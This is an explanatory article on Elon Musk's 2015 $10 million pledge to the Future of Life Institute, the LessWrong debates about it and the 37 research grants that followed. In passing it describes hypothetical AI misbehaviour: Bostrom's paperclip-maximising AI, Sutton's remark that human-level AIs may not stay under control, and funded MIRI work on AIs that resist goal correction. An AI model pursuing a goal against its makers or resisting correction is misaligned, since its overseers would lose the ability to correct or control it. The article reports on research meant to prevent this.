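# Elon Musk's 2015 gift to the Future of Life Institute: what LessWrong expected and how the grants were judged

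## What did Musk give, and what was AI safety research like at the time?

On 15 January 2015 Elon Musk, the head of the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, pledged $10 million to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a young non-profit in Boston, for research on keeping artificial intelligence beneficial to humanity. FLI gave the money out by open competition, and the first round that July funded 37 projects, with additional money from a second funder. Spending on AI safety research had been less than $2 million in all of 2014. On LessWrong, an internet forum whose members had followed the subject for years, the news started a discussion of what Musk's $10 million would do.

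AI safety is research on making AI systems do what people intend and on avoiding serious harm from them. In 2015 many people who used the term were thinking of machines that did not exist yet. The best-known account of their worry was *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. In one of its examples, an AI that manages a factory has the goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and it converts first the Earth and then a growing part of the universe into paperclips. The AI pursues exactly the goal its makers wrote down, which was the wrong one. It has not misunderstood anybody, a point that the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) stressed in its 2015 survey of the subject, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. An outcome like that would be an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of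 humanity's prospects, and the risk of one is called an existential risk.

Four small organisations worked on the problem. The oldest was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, where a handful of people did mathematical work on how to make a smarter-than-human AI behave well. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of its researchers, had co-founded it. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which Bostrom set up at Oxford in 2005, looked more broadly at how humanity might die out or lose its long-term potential. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) reviews two decades of that work. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge and FLI were newer and had similarly broad remits. FLI dated from 2014 and was run entirely by volunteers, with the MIT physicist Max Tegmark as its president. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, helped start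 both CSER and FLI and also gave money to MIRI.

According to MIRI's *2014 review* (2015), MIRI concentrated on defining open problems and making technical progress on them, while the other three did more of the public outreach, coalition-building and pitching to grantmakers.

### The Puerto Rico conference

FLI's first conference, "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", ran from 2 to 5 January 2015 in San Juan. It aimed to bring the people who build AI together with economists, lawyers and ethicists, and to identify research that would help society get the benefits of AI and avoid the pitfalls. To encourage frank talk, the organisers let in no journalists, kept the event quiet until it was over and promised not to share anyone's remarks without permission, a policy that the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) calls Chatham House Rules. Tallinn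 paid for much of the conference.

The guest list set the event apart. The scientific committee included Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook, and all three founders of DeepMind, the London company that Google had bought the year before. The group photograph shows nearly eighty people, including Tom Dietterich, president of AAAI, the leading scientific society for AI; Ilya Sutskever, then a researcher at Google; and the directors of MIRI and FHI.

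The programme had four themes: the economics of automation, how and when human-level AI might come, law and ethics, and the "intelligence explosion", the idea that an AI able to improve its own design could quickly far surpass human abilities. Musk spoke in the Sunday session on the intelligence explosion, alongside Bostrom, Tallinn and the Cornell computer scientist Bart Selman, with Yudkowsky on the panel. Some mainstream researchers were as blunt as the visitors from MIRI. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training machines by reward), said there was a significant chance that human-level AI would arrive within the audience's lifetimes and that such AIs "will not be under our control", according to the psychiatrist Scott Alexander's Slate Star Codex blog post *AI Researchers On AI Risk*.

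Open Philanthropy's staff had also been looking into AI risk and trying to work out why computer scientists responded so little to the arguments. When they heard that a conference on the subject was coming, they put most of their own inquiry on hold and went.

### The open letter and its research priorities

On 11 January FLI published an open letter. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reported over 70 initial signatories, and the total later passed 11,000. The letter is short and mild. It describes steady progress in AI, raises hopes as great as ending disease and poverty, and recommends more research to make AI systems "robust and beneficial", explaining that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The words "extinction" and "superintelligence" do not appear in it.

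That mildness helps explain the range of people who signed. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), the Future of Life Institute's letter, lists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, the three best-known pioneers of deep learning, alongside Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Musk. According to Alexander, LeCun was also one of the two researchers journalists kept quoting at the time as proof that real experts weren't worried. So people could have signed because they thought the danger was serious, or only because they thought AI should work properly.

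Open Philanthropy noticed the ambiguity and argued that the letter was a reason for concern on either reading. If the signatories thought loss of control was worth studying, their expertise was a reason to take it seriously. If they did not, then people well placed to examine the question had signed without engaging with it, and somebody ought to prepare. Only the first argument bears on how real the danger is, since the second concerns only how few people were examining it.

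A longer document came with the letter and did the work of saying what the research would be. Russell, Tegmark and Daniel Dewey, an FHI researcher, drafted the first version. As Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015), in *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence*, set it out, most of the agenda concerned the near future. Economists could forecast which jobs machines would take and in what order. Lawyers could settle who is liable when a self-driving car crashes, and whether a ban on autonomous weapons would be enforceable. For computer scientists there were four headings:

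- verification, or proving that a system meets its formal specification ("Did I build the system right?");
- validity, or making sure that a system which meets its specification has no unwanted effects ("Did I build the right system?");
- security against deliberate manipulation;
- control, or keeping the ability to correct a system once it is running.

The form of a proof about an AI system shows the difference between the first two. Such a proof establishes that if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the system's behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. Even if the proof is flawless, the system can still do harm, because φ may be false in the real world or ψ may not be what anyone wanted. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible dumps out its dirt and cleans it up again, over and over. Verification cannot catch a wrong ψ, because nobody has a formal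 definition of "desirable" to check it against.

Only the last part of the document discussed machines that might surpass people at most cognitive tasks. It argued that the chance of building such machines need only be non-negligible to justify working on them, just as a small chance of fire is enough to justify home insurance. One problem it raised was how to verify a system that rewrites itself. A formal system cannot, in any straightforward way, prove that another as powerful as itself is reliable without running into Gödel's incompleteness theorem. MIRI had been publishing on this obstacle since 2013, so a mainstream agenda now included its kind of work, though near the end.

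### The pledge

Four days after the letter came the money. Musk tied the one to the other in the announcement, which Siegel (2015), in *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*, reprinted in part: leading AI researchers were saying that AI safety was important, and "I agree with them, so I'm today committing $10M". (The phrase "AI safety" was Musk's. The letter does not use it.)

FLI would award the money through an open competition for applicants anywhere in the world, which MIRI, FHI and CSER could enter on the same terms as anyone else. According to CSER (2015), which counted Musk among its advisers, most of the funds would go to technical research on AI and the rest to related work in economics, law, ethics and policy. The program would also pay for meetings and outreach, and FLI's later list of suitable topics included summer schools for AI graduate students and symposia for journalists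 and policymakers.

FLI distributed the money through a request for proposals (RFP), a funder's public call for researchers to apply for money on a stated subject. RFPs are routine in most sciences, but Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) describes this one as the first to seek out mainstream academic work on AI safety. It also records that the first round would spend about $6 million of the $10 million, and that Musk's terms required FLI to pay this out at $2 million a year for three years. Future of Life Institute (2018) announced a second round funded from the same pledge.

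### What the field had lived on

To show how large $10 million was, the table lists the finances of the existing organisations, taken from MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014), MIRI's review of the following year and Open Philanthropy's survey. The last row is a later estimate for the whole field, from AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017).

| Organisation | Period | Amount | What the figure counts |
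|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | March 2013 to February 2014 | about $1.57 million | donations, without gifts in kind |
| MIRI | 2014 | $1,237,557 | contributions |
| FHI | 2013 | about £700,000 (roughly $1 million) | budget for all its subjects |
| CSER and FLI | before 2015 | no figure | too new |
| All AI safety work | 2014 | about $1.75 million | spending, almost all at FHI and MIRI |

Musk's pledge therefore equaled more than five years of the field's spending at the 2014 rate, or eight years of donations to MIRI. But the terms required the money to be spread out, and two million dollars a year would roughly double the field's 2014 spending, rather than increase it sixfold as the full pledge would in a single year.

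The comparison also depends on what one counts. The AI Impacts estimate includes only people who saw themselves as working on AI safety, and leaves out computer scientists who worked on verification or control for other reasons. But the research priorities document listed such work as relevant, and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded some of it. Spending was already much more than $1.75 million under the letter's broad definition of the field, but tiny under the narrower one that people at MIRI and FHI cared about, which covered only work on keeping very advanced AI from causing a catastrophe.

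MIRI's accounts show how little support there was. A third of the 2013 total was one gift of cryptocurrency from the programmer Jed McCaleb. The institute began applying for grants late that year and had received none by the following April. It started 2014 with one full-time technical researcher and had four by March 2015. MIRI's *January 2015 Newsletter* (2015) reported that more than 80 donors had given $200,000 in its winter fundraiser, a fiftieth of what Musk pledged two weeks later.

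A separate question was whether the field had room for more funding, meaning how much more money a cause or organisation could use well at a given time. Nick Beckstead, a research fellow at FHI, asked Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh about this in an April 2014 call, the notes of which are kept by Open Philanthropy (2014). Ó hÉigeartaigh managed much of FHI's daily business and was helping to get CSER going. At MIRI the answer was mixed. Its director, Luke Muehlhauser, had set out to raise $1.7 million for 2014, then chose to put effort into recruiting instead, and still judged that the research program had grown too slowly. He blamed a shortage of staff to run the recruiting, which more money would have helped with, but not quickly.

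Much of the field's limited funding came from readers of LessWrong, a forum for discussing how to reason and decide better. It opened in 2009 and grew out of essays Yudkowsky had first written for a blog called Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky was also MIRI's most prominent researcher, and his essays often discussed AI, so people who came for advice on clear thinking also read the argument that AI could be dangerous. When MIRI asked its larger donors of 2013 how they had first heard of it, 21 of about 35 named Yudkowsky's posts on one of the two sites. Four more had found it through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, fan fiction that Yudkowsky was publishing online in instalments. MIRI found it very hard to win donors who had not already spent time in these circles.

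Outside them, the subject had a poor reputation. Alexander, who became interested in AI risk around 2007, recalled that skeptics then usually said to come back when someone other than "random Internet crackpots" believed in it. After Stephen Hawking, Bill Gates and Musk spoke up, skeptics said instead that celebrities might worry, but the people who actually built AI never did. Alexander thought this had always been unfair, and could list about a dozen eminent researchers, going back to Alan Turing, who had taken the possibility seriously. But before January 2015, hardly any university computer scientist had been able to get a grant to work on the problem.

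## What did LessWrong commenters expect the money to do?

LessWrong member Paul Crowley posted FLI's announcement on the forum on the day of the pledge. Some commenters had a direct interest. Victoria Krakovna was a co-founder of FLI, and another commenter, who signed off as "Sean (CSER)", was presumably Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had been helping to set up that centre.

### Why a grant fund, and why at FLI

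One commenter asked why Musk had picked FLI over FHI, MIRI, CSER, a university or a new organisation, and why he had set up a grant fund instead of paying researchers directly. FLI seemed an odd choice because it had no paid staff and was less than a year old.

Sean left it to FLI to explain Musk's motives, but believed that the proposal had come from Tegmark and the people around him, and fully supported it. Sean's first reason was that an open fund would let every existing organisation draw up a research plan and compete, whereas a gift to one organisation would have favoured it over the others. This meant CSER had to compete too, but it still publicly welcomed the gift the same day. The second reason was that a number of AI researchers who had never worked on risk had come to the Puerto Rico conference, and many more had signed the open letter. Signing a letter takes little effort, and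 Sean saw the grants as a way to get these people to do safety research.

Sean also predicted that FLI would receive many more excellent proposals than it could pay for. Sean expected the shortfall to be useful because it would show that the field had plenty of tractable problems and work that people could start right away, which should bring in more AI researchers and funders. Sean called the gift "seed funding for the whole field of AI safety", and Krakovna seconded the answer "as an FLI person".

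This depends on the unfunded applications being "excellent". Almost any offer of $10 million will attract more applications than it can fund, and computer scientists, like anyone else, can describe work they already planned to do in a funder's terms. Other funders would have a reason to come in only if they found projects worth paying for among the rejected applications.

Another commenter guessed at Musk's thinking. FLI had a "star-studded advisory board", which made it a good public face for AI safety. It was young, but it seemed to have handled the open letter well, with 3,685 signatures by the commenter's count. And since FLI would only be handing out grants, its record as an organisation mattered less than usual, and it could rely on people from MIRI and FHI to judge the applications. Somebody replied that most of the signatures had come in after Musk tweeted about the letter. That weakens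 the guess about FLI's handling of the letter, because the total then reflected Musk's following at least as much as FLI's competence.

The same commenter thought that Musk had chosen grants because grant money is the main thing that motivates researchers. On this reading, he wanted to change the priorities of AI research in general, which a few more safety researchers would not do. The commenter also thought a competition could reach people in prestigious academic jobs who didn't want to leave "for a fledgling new institute". This seems right, if incomplete. In early 2015, someone who wanted to work full-time on the long-term problem had little choice but to join MIRI or FHI, and few tenured professors were likely to. With a grant, they could stay where they were and put a student on the problem.

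### Should other donors now give elsewhere?

One commenter thought the gift was almost as much as all organisations had ever received for research on existential risk from AI. Another agreed and suggested looking at MIRI's list of top donors. Neither calculated a total, but the claim is plausible. FHI had existed for nine years and MIRI for longer, but both probably had less money in their early years than in 2014.

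One commenter welcomed the gift but wondered whether donors should now look for existential risks that were more underfunded than AI. Marginal returns, the good that the next dollar does, tend to fall as a cause gets more money, because the best opportunities are funded first. The commenter wrote that it usually takes a very large sum to change which cause has the highest marginal return, but that this was a pretty large donation.

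A commenter who called FHI's and CSER's work "the work we're doing" replied that the answer would depend on how many other funders the gift drew to AI. The commenter said that the money alone was nowhere near enough for the best possible progress, and that people should not think it had "solved" the problem. The commenter added that even if FHI and CSER won grants, their share would fall far short of what their AI research programmes needed, and presumed the same was true of MIRI. An employee of an organisation that depends on donations would be expected to say something like this, so the claim of need deserves some discount.

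The writer's comparison with biology does not depend on that interest. People who study how a disease might cause a global catastrophe can draw on research in biosafety (preventing laboratory accidents) and biosecurity (preventing deliberate misuse), which many more scientists do for ordinary reasons. AI safety had no such body of research. The few people in the field had worked on fundamental questions about general AI and on outlining the challenges ahead. Most of Musk's money would go to technical work by AI researchers, which could start to fill that gap. If so, the gift might raise the value of a donation to MIRI or FHI, since their staff would have more research to build on and more colleagues to talk to.

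The discussion of other risks turned to GiveWell, the charity evaluator that ran Open Philanthropy with the foundation Good Ventures. GiveWell was already looking into biological threats, nuclear weapons, solar storms and interruptions to agriculture. It was less clear whether it should now add AI to its priorities. The open letter was a reason to take the risk more seriously, but Musk's donation was a sign that the field would have less room for more funding in the near term. The conclusion in the thread was that it "could go either way".

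Musk's $10 million also looked smaller when compared with other funders' giving. GiveWell and Good Ventures were moving tens of millions of dollars a year, and had talked of putting quite a bit more than Musk's donation into whatever areas Open Philanthropy chose. But a field may be able to absorb money only so fast, even when it still has uses for more, and in that case it is more efficient to increase spending gradually.

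MIRI's trouble with recruiting in 2014 supports the worry that the field could not absorb the money quickly. But that problem mostly affects organisations that have to hire and train newcomers. The grant fund was aimed at people like professors with working laboratories, who can take on a new project within months. Musk's terms also spread the payments out, which helped make growth more gradual.

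### How to buy research

Krakovna had promised in FLI's announcement that anybody could apply and "the best ideas will win". John Maxwell, a LessWrong member, was not sure they would. As Maxwell understood it, grantwriting is a separate skill from research and makes people more likely to get grants, so a funder that wanted the best research would need to correct for it. Maxwell admitted to having little experience of academia, and said the worry might be misplaced if grantwriting is perhaps mostly a matter of knowing what the usual funders like to see, since FLI was not a usual funder.

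In a survey of LessWrong readers, 7% had a PhD and 9.9% worked in academic computer science, so some might know how to fund research effectively. For this reason, Maxwell (2015) opened *Purchasing research effectively open thread* on 21 January, which drew fifteen comments.

Maxwell listed questions and gave tentative answers. Spending slowly would let a funder see what worked and give more to the researchers who did well, and later grantees could build on earlier results, while spending quickly would bring results sooner. A commenter called Salemicus opposed delay, arguing that bureaucracies drift from their purpose as they age. Salemicus cited the Ford Foundation and the March of Dimes as examples, and thought the Gates Foundation had set itself an expiry date for this reason.

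Maxwell also asked whether to make a few large grants, which might attract better-qualified people, or many small ones, which would let more people follow more leads. Richard Kennaway thought the two options were less different than they looked. Someone who receives a very large grant has to decide how to divide it and usually ends up running something much like another grant program, so the choice is partly about who divides the money.

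To get round polished applications, Maxwell suggested putting proposals up for public comment before FLI decided, or even running a prediction market in which people would bet on how well the projects would turn out. The obvious drawback was that researchers might not want to show half-developed ideas to rivals. Maxwell also suggested that FLI's grants might carry prestige beyond their money, as a Rhodes Scholarship does, and so help make AI risk a respectable subject. Results that were impressive by conventional standards might do the same by association.

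The main alternative to FLI's plan came from Vaniver, who thought the best way to fund academic research was probably to fund think tanks. Vaniver's model was the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, which the Koch family has supported and whose fellows include the economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson. Vaniver argued that researchers are cheap to support, and that putting many like-minded ones in the same institution has useful social effects that scattered grants would not produce. This is a decent argument for giving the money to MIRI or FHI. It fits Musk's program less well, because a think tank brings together people who already agree, and Sean wanted the money to reach researchers who had not yet taken up the subject. Vaniver also said later in the thread that think tanks mostly do policy research. A plasma physics think tank, for example, would work out which projects the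 field should pursue and leave others to build the reactors. Musk's program was mostly meant to fund technical work.

Several commenters then argued about whether researchers are cheap. Lumifer pointed out that high-energy physicists are not. Krakovna, writing as Vika, said that statisticians and data scientists mostly need computing power, which was "fairly cheap these days". A commenter called asr replied that they also need data, which somebody has to pay to collect. Governments spend huge sums on censuses and electronic health records, asr said, and the analysis looks cheap only because the data has already been paid for. Ilya Shpitser noted that endowed chairs (permanently funded professorships) are pretty expensive too.

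SanguineEmpiricist raised the most basic doubt, that a substantial amount of important research is not directed at anything in particular. Funders who choose projects for their expected usefulness will miss the discoveries that come from such research. The commenter liked the idea of the thread but urged caution, because "'research funding' is like crack to rationalists".

One member's attempt to apply shows some of these questions at work. *Request for proposals for Musk/FLI grants* (2015) brought FLI's call to LessWrong and invited members to enter. Kaj Sotala, a research associate at MIRI, had at least three ideas:

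- how an AI could learn concepts, on which Sotala had already written a paper;
- what human values and preferences actually are, drawing on fields from neuroscience to economics;
- how an AI that discovers its picture of the world is wrong could carry its values over into a new one.

For the last, Sotala pointed to physics, where quantum mechanics replaced classical mechanics without making the old observations false, so there had to be some mapping from the old concepts to the new. An AI might use such a mapping to find what it had valued under the old picture.

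Some of the advice Sotala got was about grantwriting. One person recommended choosing the idea with the strongest case for meeting FLI's criteria, "Topical and Impactful". Another guessed that the question about human values would not get much money, since FLI seemed to prefer projects "more directly connected to code". Sotala then admitted that the real obstacle was self-doubt, not the choice of topic. Sotala did fine at "vague philosophizing" but might not be able to do rigorous technical work, and teaching rationality and building a community might be a better use of the time. The answer was that hardly anyone else was working on concept formation, which universities underfunded and industry found too long-term. Sotala sent in the concept-learning proposal.

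### Terminators and critics

Krakovna wrote in the January thread that FLI was "super excited" about how things were going, apart from "alarmist media coverage full of Terminators", which she said had probably been unavoidable. The headlines fit her description. Engadget ran *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI from going full Skynet*, a reference to the computer system that tries to wipe out humanity in the *Terminator* films. The Escapist illustrated *Elon Musk Fears the Robot Apocalypse, Donates $10 Million to Stop it* with a picture of a Terminator. The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk spends $10 million to stop robot uprising* (2015) was more sober below the headline, and reported that FLI did not want to halt AI research.

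Other critics thought the discussion focused on the wrong problems. Shanks (2015), in *Perils of Artificial Intelligence*, objected that theorists were discussing risks in the abstract while companies were making money from what they could learn about people's purchases, health and even emotions. Shanks granted that FLI's research priorities mentioned privacy and jobs, but wanted more attention to concentrations of wealth and power.

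One LessWrong commenter linked to an article by Dale Carrico, a persistent critic of futurism, but said more about how few comments Carrico's blog posts attracted than about the argument. Carrico generally argues that existing machines are not intelligent and that calling them intelligent does harm, because it shifts responsibility for dangerous devices from their owners, designers and users to the devices themselves, and devalues the intelligence of actual people. Someone who agrees would expect a program for keeping AI "beneficial" to add to the confusion. But much of what FLI proposed to fund, such as proving that software meets its specification or deciding who is liable for a crash, does not require anyone to believe that the machine is intelligent.

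Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) set out to defend FLI but raised a more awkward problem for it. The article, whose author found the open letter almost bloodless, accused journalists of lying about it. Bart Selman of Cornell, who had helped with the letter, told the magazine that AI taking over was one thing people could worry about, but "it's not that big of a worry for us". He was more concerned that, for example, a mortgage company's software might break privacy law by digging too deep into an applicant's data.

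Selman also doubted that an AI could rapidly improve itself, because in many computing problems the work grows exponentially with the number of variables. If each extra variable doubles the work, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more variables, so adding resources may help surprisingly little. Selman thought superintelligence was a subject for "a few people", who would first have to define the problem.

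Musk then made his pledge, and in a video he spoke of scenarios from which human civilisation would not recover. Popular Science added an update conceding that its article had underplayed FLI's interest in superintelligence, or perhaps had underestimated "just how panicked Elon Musk is". At least one of the mainstream scientists the program hoped to involve was thinking mainly about mortgages. Musk and that scientist could support the same fund, but they would have been pleased by quite different grants.

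### Would FLI pay for MIRI's mathematics?

LessWrong had its own version of this disagreement four months later, while FLI was still choosing the grant winners. On 21 May 2015 Mark Friedenbach, who had been running a reading group on Yudkowsky's essays, announced his departure in *Leaving LessWrong for a more rational life*. He had come to think that philosophy, as generally practised, can spoil clear thinking as badly as politics does. In the comments he praised FLI as the only AI risk organisation doing meaningful research based on evidence. Another commenter asked whether FLI had done any research, since it seemed only to be handing out Musk's money. Friedenbach liked that FLI was spreading the money broadly, including to shorter-term safety problems, and so connecting worries about AI risk to the work computer scientists did.

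He hoped that Sotala's proposal would win, and he thought MIRI might well get a grant from FLI for something slightly different from its usual work. But he would be "very, very disappointed" if FLI paid for the mathematics that MIRI had been promoting in its workshops, and he would withdraw his endorsement if a significant part of the budget went there. He meant work on models of intelligence that no real computer could run, on decision theory (how an ideal agent should choose), and on the difficulty of getting a formal system to prove that an equally powerful one is reliable. He did not expect FLI to fund this work. He argued that if Musk and the others had believed in MIRI's agenda, they would have given MIRI the money instead of creating their own organisation.

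That inference is weak. Musk had not created FLI, and in January Sean had given good reasons, unrelated to MIRI's merits, for holding an open competition. Someone who thought highly of MIRI could still want to bring in a hundred computer scientists who had never heard of it.

One of Friedenbach's opponents pointed out that FLI's research priorities cited four MIRI papers and invited work that would "extend or critique" MIRI's approaches. Another, counting more broadly, found that of 95 references, six were technical reports that MIRI had published only on its own website, five more were by its staff or research associates, and another eight tended to agree with MIRI. The call for proposals also gave priority to research that would still matter if AI became far more capable. Such research could deal with more capable systems directly, as MIRI's did, or take a first step by working on a present-day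 problem, as Friedenbach preferred.

A citation shows less support than a grant, however, and an invitation to critique somebody is not much of an endorsement. The commenter who had counted four papers added that if FLI funded no MIRI projects, the more likely explanation would be that MIRI had enough money from elsewhere. Whatever happened in July, the commenter could therefore keep believing that FLI and MIRI agreed, whereas Friedenbach had at least named a result that would change his mind.

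## How was the money given out, and who received it?

FLI issued its call for proposals on 22 January 2015, a week after Musk's pledge. Short proposals were due by 1 March, and applicants invited to a second round had until 17 May to submit full ones. FLI announced the winners on 1 July. *Grants Timeline* (Kumar, 2016) lists 1 September as the start date, with one-year grants ending the next August and the longest in August 2018. Daniel Dewey, who had helped draft the research priorities, oversaw the grants as an FLI program officer.

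### The rules

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) invited researchers at universities and other non-profits to apply for about $6 million. Most of it was for project grants of roughly $100,000 to $500,000, each paying a small team to work on one problem for up to three years. FLI also invited applications for center grants of roughly $500,000 to $1.5 million, each to set up a research center that could pass some of its money on to others. According to FLI's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015), these centers had to work on AI policy, including forecasts of how AI would develop under different policies. A mathematics research group like MIRI could therefore realistically apply only for a project grant.

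Proposals had to be "topical" and "impactful". Topical research aimed to make AI more robust or beneficial, rather than more capable. Vanian (2015), in *Why Elon Musk is donating millions to make artificial intelligence safer*, reports that Dewey compared this distinction to a nuclear power plant, where one engineer tries to make the reactor more efficient and another makes sure it doesn't blow up. Impact was judged by expected good per dollar. Reviewers would weigh scientific merit, cost, the applicant's qualifications and what the grant might do for the applicant's career. A project that was unlikely to succeed could still be funded if the possible payoff was large enough. FLI did not want to pay for work that the National Science Foundation, DARPA or a company would normally fund.

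The first round was easy to enter. A project proposal was 300 to 500 words long, with a rough budget and a CV. Applicants did not need earlier publications on the subject, which few computer scientists had. The second round required a proposal of up to 15 pages, a detailed budget and the names of three referees. Outside experts reviewed these full proposals in confidence, and a panel then ranked them.

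Nearly 300 applicants asked for $105 million in total, more than 17 times what the call offered. The Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) says there were 16 reviewers.

### Open Philanthropy joins the review

Open Philanthropy, which did not run the program, followed the competition from its announcement to see whether good proposals would go unfunded. Howie Lempel, its program officer for global catastrophic risks, read the first-round applications with Dario Amodei, an AI researcher who advised Open Philanthropy and now heads the AI company Anthropic. They concluded that with $6 million, FLI would have to turn down a number of promising proposals.

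Around May, Open Philanthropy told FLI to expect at least $1 million. It settled on $1,186,000 at the panel's meeting in late June, where its representatives focused on the proposals whose funding depended on the extra money. This was enough to fund all the proposals the panel had judged strongest. Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) estimates that about eight of the 37 winners had been below the cut-off before Open Philanthropy chose the amount, though FLI might have funded some of them anyway by shrinking other grants.

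Musk's limit of $2 million a year made the shortage worse, because the projects were all due to start at about the same time. If FLI gave $200,000 to a one-year project, $200,000 would go unspent in each of the next two years. FLI could therefore give out the full $6 million only if every project lasted three years, though Open Philanthropy's money could cover shorter ones. Lempel also helped rework the budgets of about ten projects, spreading some over a longer period.

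Open Philanthropy, the second funder, also gained a say in the review because it might make a grant, and this was a major reason it considered one. Amodei, who was advising Open Philanthropy, joined the review panel and argued for 11 proposals to go through to the second round. Ten did, and Open Philanthropy's impression was that they would not have made it without him. Four of the ten won grants, the panel rejected four, and the other two either lost or withdrew. About one in nine of the winning projects would therefore probably not have reached the second round without his support.

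FLI was raising funds from Open Philanthropy at the time, so it had a reason to think there was more good work than money. After the first round, it gave Open Philanthropy an estimate of how many high-quality proposals it had, based on a poll of reviewers. Open Philanthropy's staff then read the proposals, which gives better evidence than FLI's word alone. They found significantly fewer very strong proposals than the estimate implied, but still more than $6 million would cover.

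This check was not fully independent, though. Open Philanthropy disclosed that Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's former director, now worked at GiveWell. It also disclosed that Nick Beckstead, who took part in the decision, had worked at FHI and was a friend of Dewey's. Five applicants had ties to FHI, and two proposals came from MIRI. In a field this small, it would have been hard to find knowledgeable people who didn't know the applicants.

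Open Philanthropy heard applicants' complaints through its technical advisers. Some applicants were confused about indirect costs, the part of a grant that a university takes for buildings and administration. FLI capped these at 15%, well below what American universities usually charge, and applicants were unsure whether to negotiate with their institutions. Others worried about who was on the panel.

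The call had suggested at least $100,000 for a project, but FLI then told finalists that they would have a better chance if they asked for less, because it wanted to fund more projects. An established laboratory may not find a 15-page proposal worth writing for that little. Several applicants told Open Philanthropy that they were thinking of withdrawing. They stayed in, but some applicants with strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between the rounds. Open Philanthropy suspected that this was partly why deep learning, the method behind most of today's AI, was somewhat under-represented among the winners. Fuxin Li's "Understanding when a deep network is going to be wrong" is the only one of the 37 titles that mentions it.

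Lempel took the complaints to FLI and asked for changes in how it communicated with applicants, most of which he believes FLI made.

### The 37 awards

Tegmark (2015), in *And the winners are…*, put the total at about $7 million. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has also put it at $7.1 million in its annual report and $6.5 million on its *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* page. The individual awards add up to $6,704,830. The table groups them by subject and compares the totals with the rough split FLI expected in its call for proposals.

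| Subject | Awards | Amount | Share | Expected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 25 | $4,031,833 | 60% | 50% |
| AI policy (the Oxford–Cambridge center) | 1 | $1,500,000 | 22% | 20% |
| Law, ethics, economics and forecasting | 7 | $724,190 | 11% | 15% |
| Conferences and education | 4 | $448,807 | 7% | 15% |

A few projects could go in more than one row. Michael Wellman's $200,000 study of AI threats to the financial system, for example, counts as computer science.

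The only center grant went to Bostrom, for a policy research center that FHI would run jointly with CSER. It was the largest grant the rules allowed, and about one and a half times FHI's 2013 budget. Oxford University's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) announced that FHI would become the world's largest institute working on the long-term prospect of smarter-than-human AI, though the field was still small at the time.

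The project grants were much smaller, with a median of about $130,000. Ten of the 32 were below $100,000, the usual minimum given in the call. Stuart Russell, who had also helped write the research priorities, received the largest, $342,727, for work on giving machines the right values.

Twenty-nine of the 37 winners applied from universities, five of them from Stanford, and these 29 received about 86% of the money. The winners included Dietterich, the president of AAAI; Manuela Veloso, a past president; and Francesca Rossi, who led the main international AI conference organisation. FHI, CSER and MIRI together received about $2 million, or 30% of the total, and three quarters of that was for the center.

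The technical projects show how broadly FLI had defined its subject. Dietterich received $200,000 for work on AI systems that notice situations their designers never anticipated. Such a system would first rule out unsafe actions, then look for the most useful one or ask a person for help. The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* quotes Dietterich calling the problem "unknown unknowns".

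Owain Evans at FHI received $227,212 to work on how an AI could learn what people want by watching what they do. Existing algorithms assumed that people always choose the best action for their goals, so the algorithms would infer that a procrastinator prefers to leave work unfinished. Evans planned to build human failings like procrastination into the model.

Long Ouyang's $99,750 project dealt with programs that write other programs from a short description of what the user wants. Such a program might return just "a" when the user asks for a word that starts with the letter "a". That answer meets the specification but doesn't help the user, which makes it a small example of the research agenda's validity problem.

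MIRI received $250,000 for the kind of mathematics that Mark Friedenbach, in May, had hoped FLI would not fund. Benja Fallenstein, who led the project, planned to develop toy models of an AI that does not resist when its programmers try to correct its goals, and to do formal work on agents that are part of the world they reason about. Ramana Kumar at Cambridge received $36,750 to study how a formal system could trust another as powerful as itself, the obstacle Friedenbach had mentioned. Several partial solutions existed on paper, and Kumar planned to implement them in software so that people could study how they worked.

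FLI also gave Bas Steunebrink of the Swiss laboratory IDSIA $196,650 to develop a rival approach, in which a machine makes small, reversible changes to itself and keeps those that experience supports. Steunebrink argued that proofs about self-improving machines ran into paradoxes and needed unrealistic assumptions, "thus not proving much at all". Backing both approaches was reasonable, because the panel could not have known which would turn out better.

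Kaj Sotala received the smallest of the 37 awards, $20,000 for "Teaching AI Systems Human Values Through Human-Like Concept Learning". This was a fifth of the usual minimum. FLI accepted several short proposals from each lead researcher but would invite only one full proposal. Sotala had reasoned that the first stage "doesn't commit me to anything yet", and later reported in *Request for proposals for Musk/FLI grants* that the concept-learning proposal had reached the second round. Another of Sotala's ideas, on how an AI could keep its values when its picture of the world changes, also received some funding, because MIRI listed the same problem among those it hoped to start on in its own funded project.

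### Had FLI slighted MIRI?

In a July discussion of the winners on LessWrong, one commenter found it strange that there was no direct investment in MIRI, since most of the ideas in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had supposedly come from Yudkowsky. But the grants did include $250,000 for Fallenstein, who worked at MIRI, as another commenter pointed out. That commenter also noted that the project had the same title as MIRI's research agenda.

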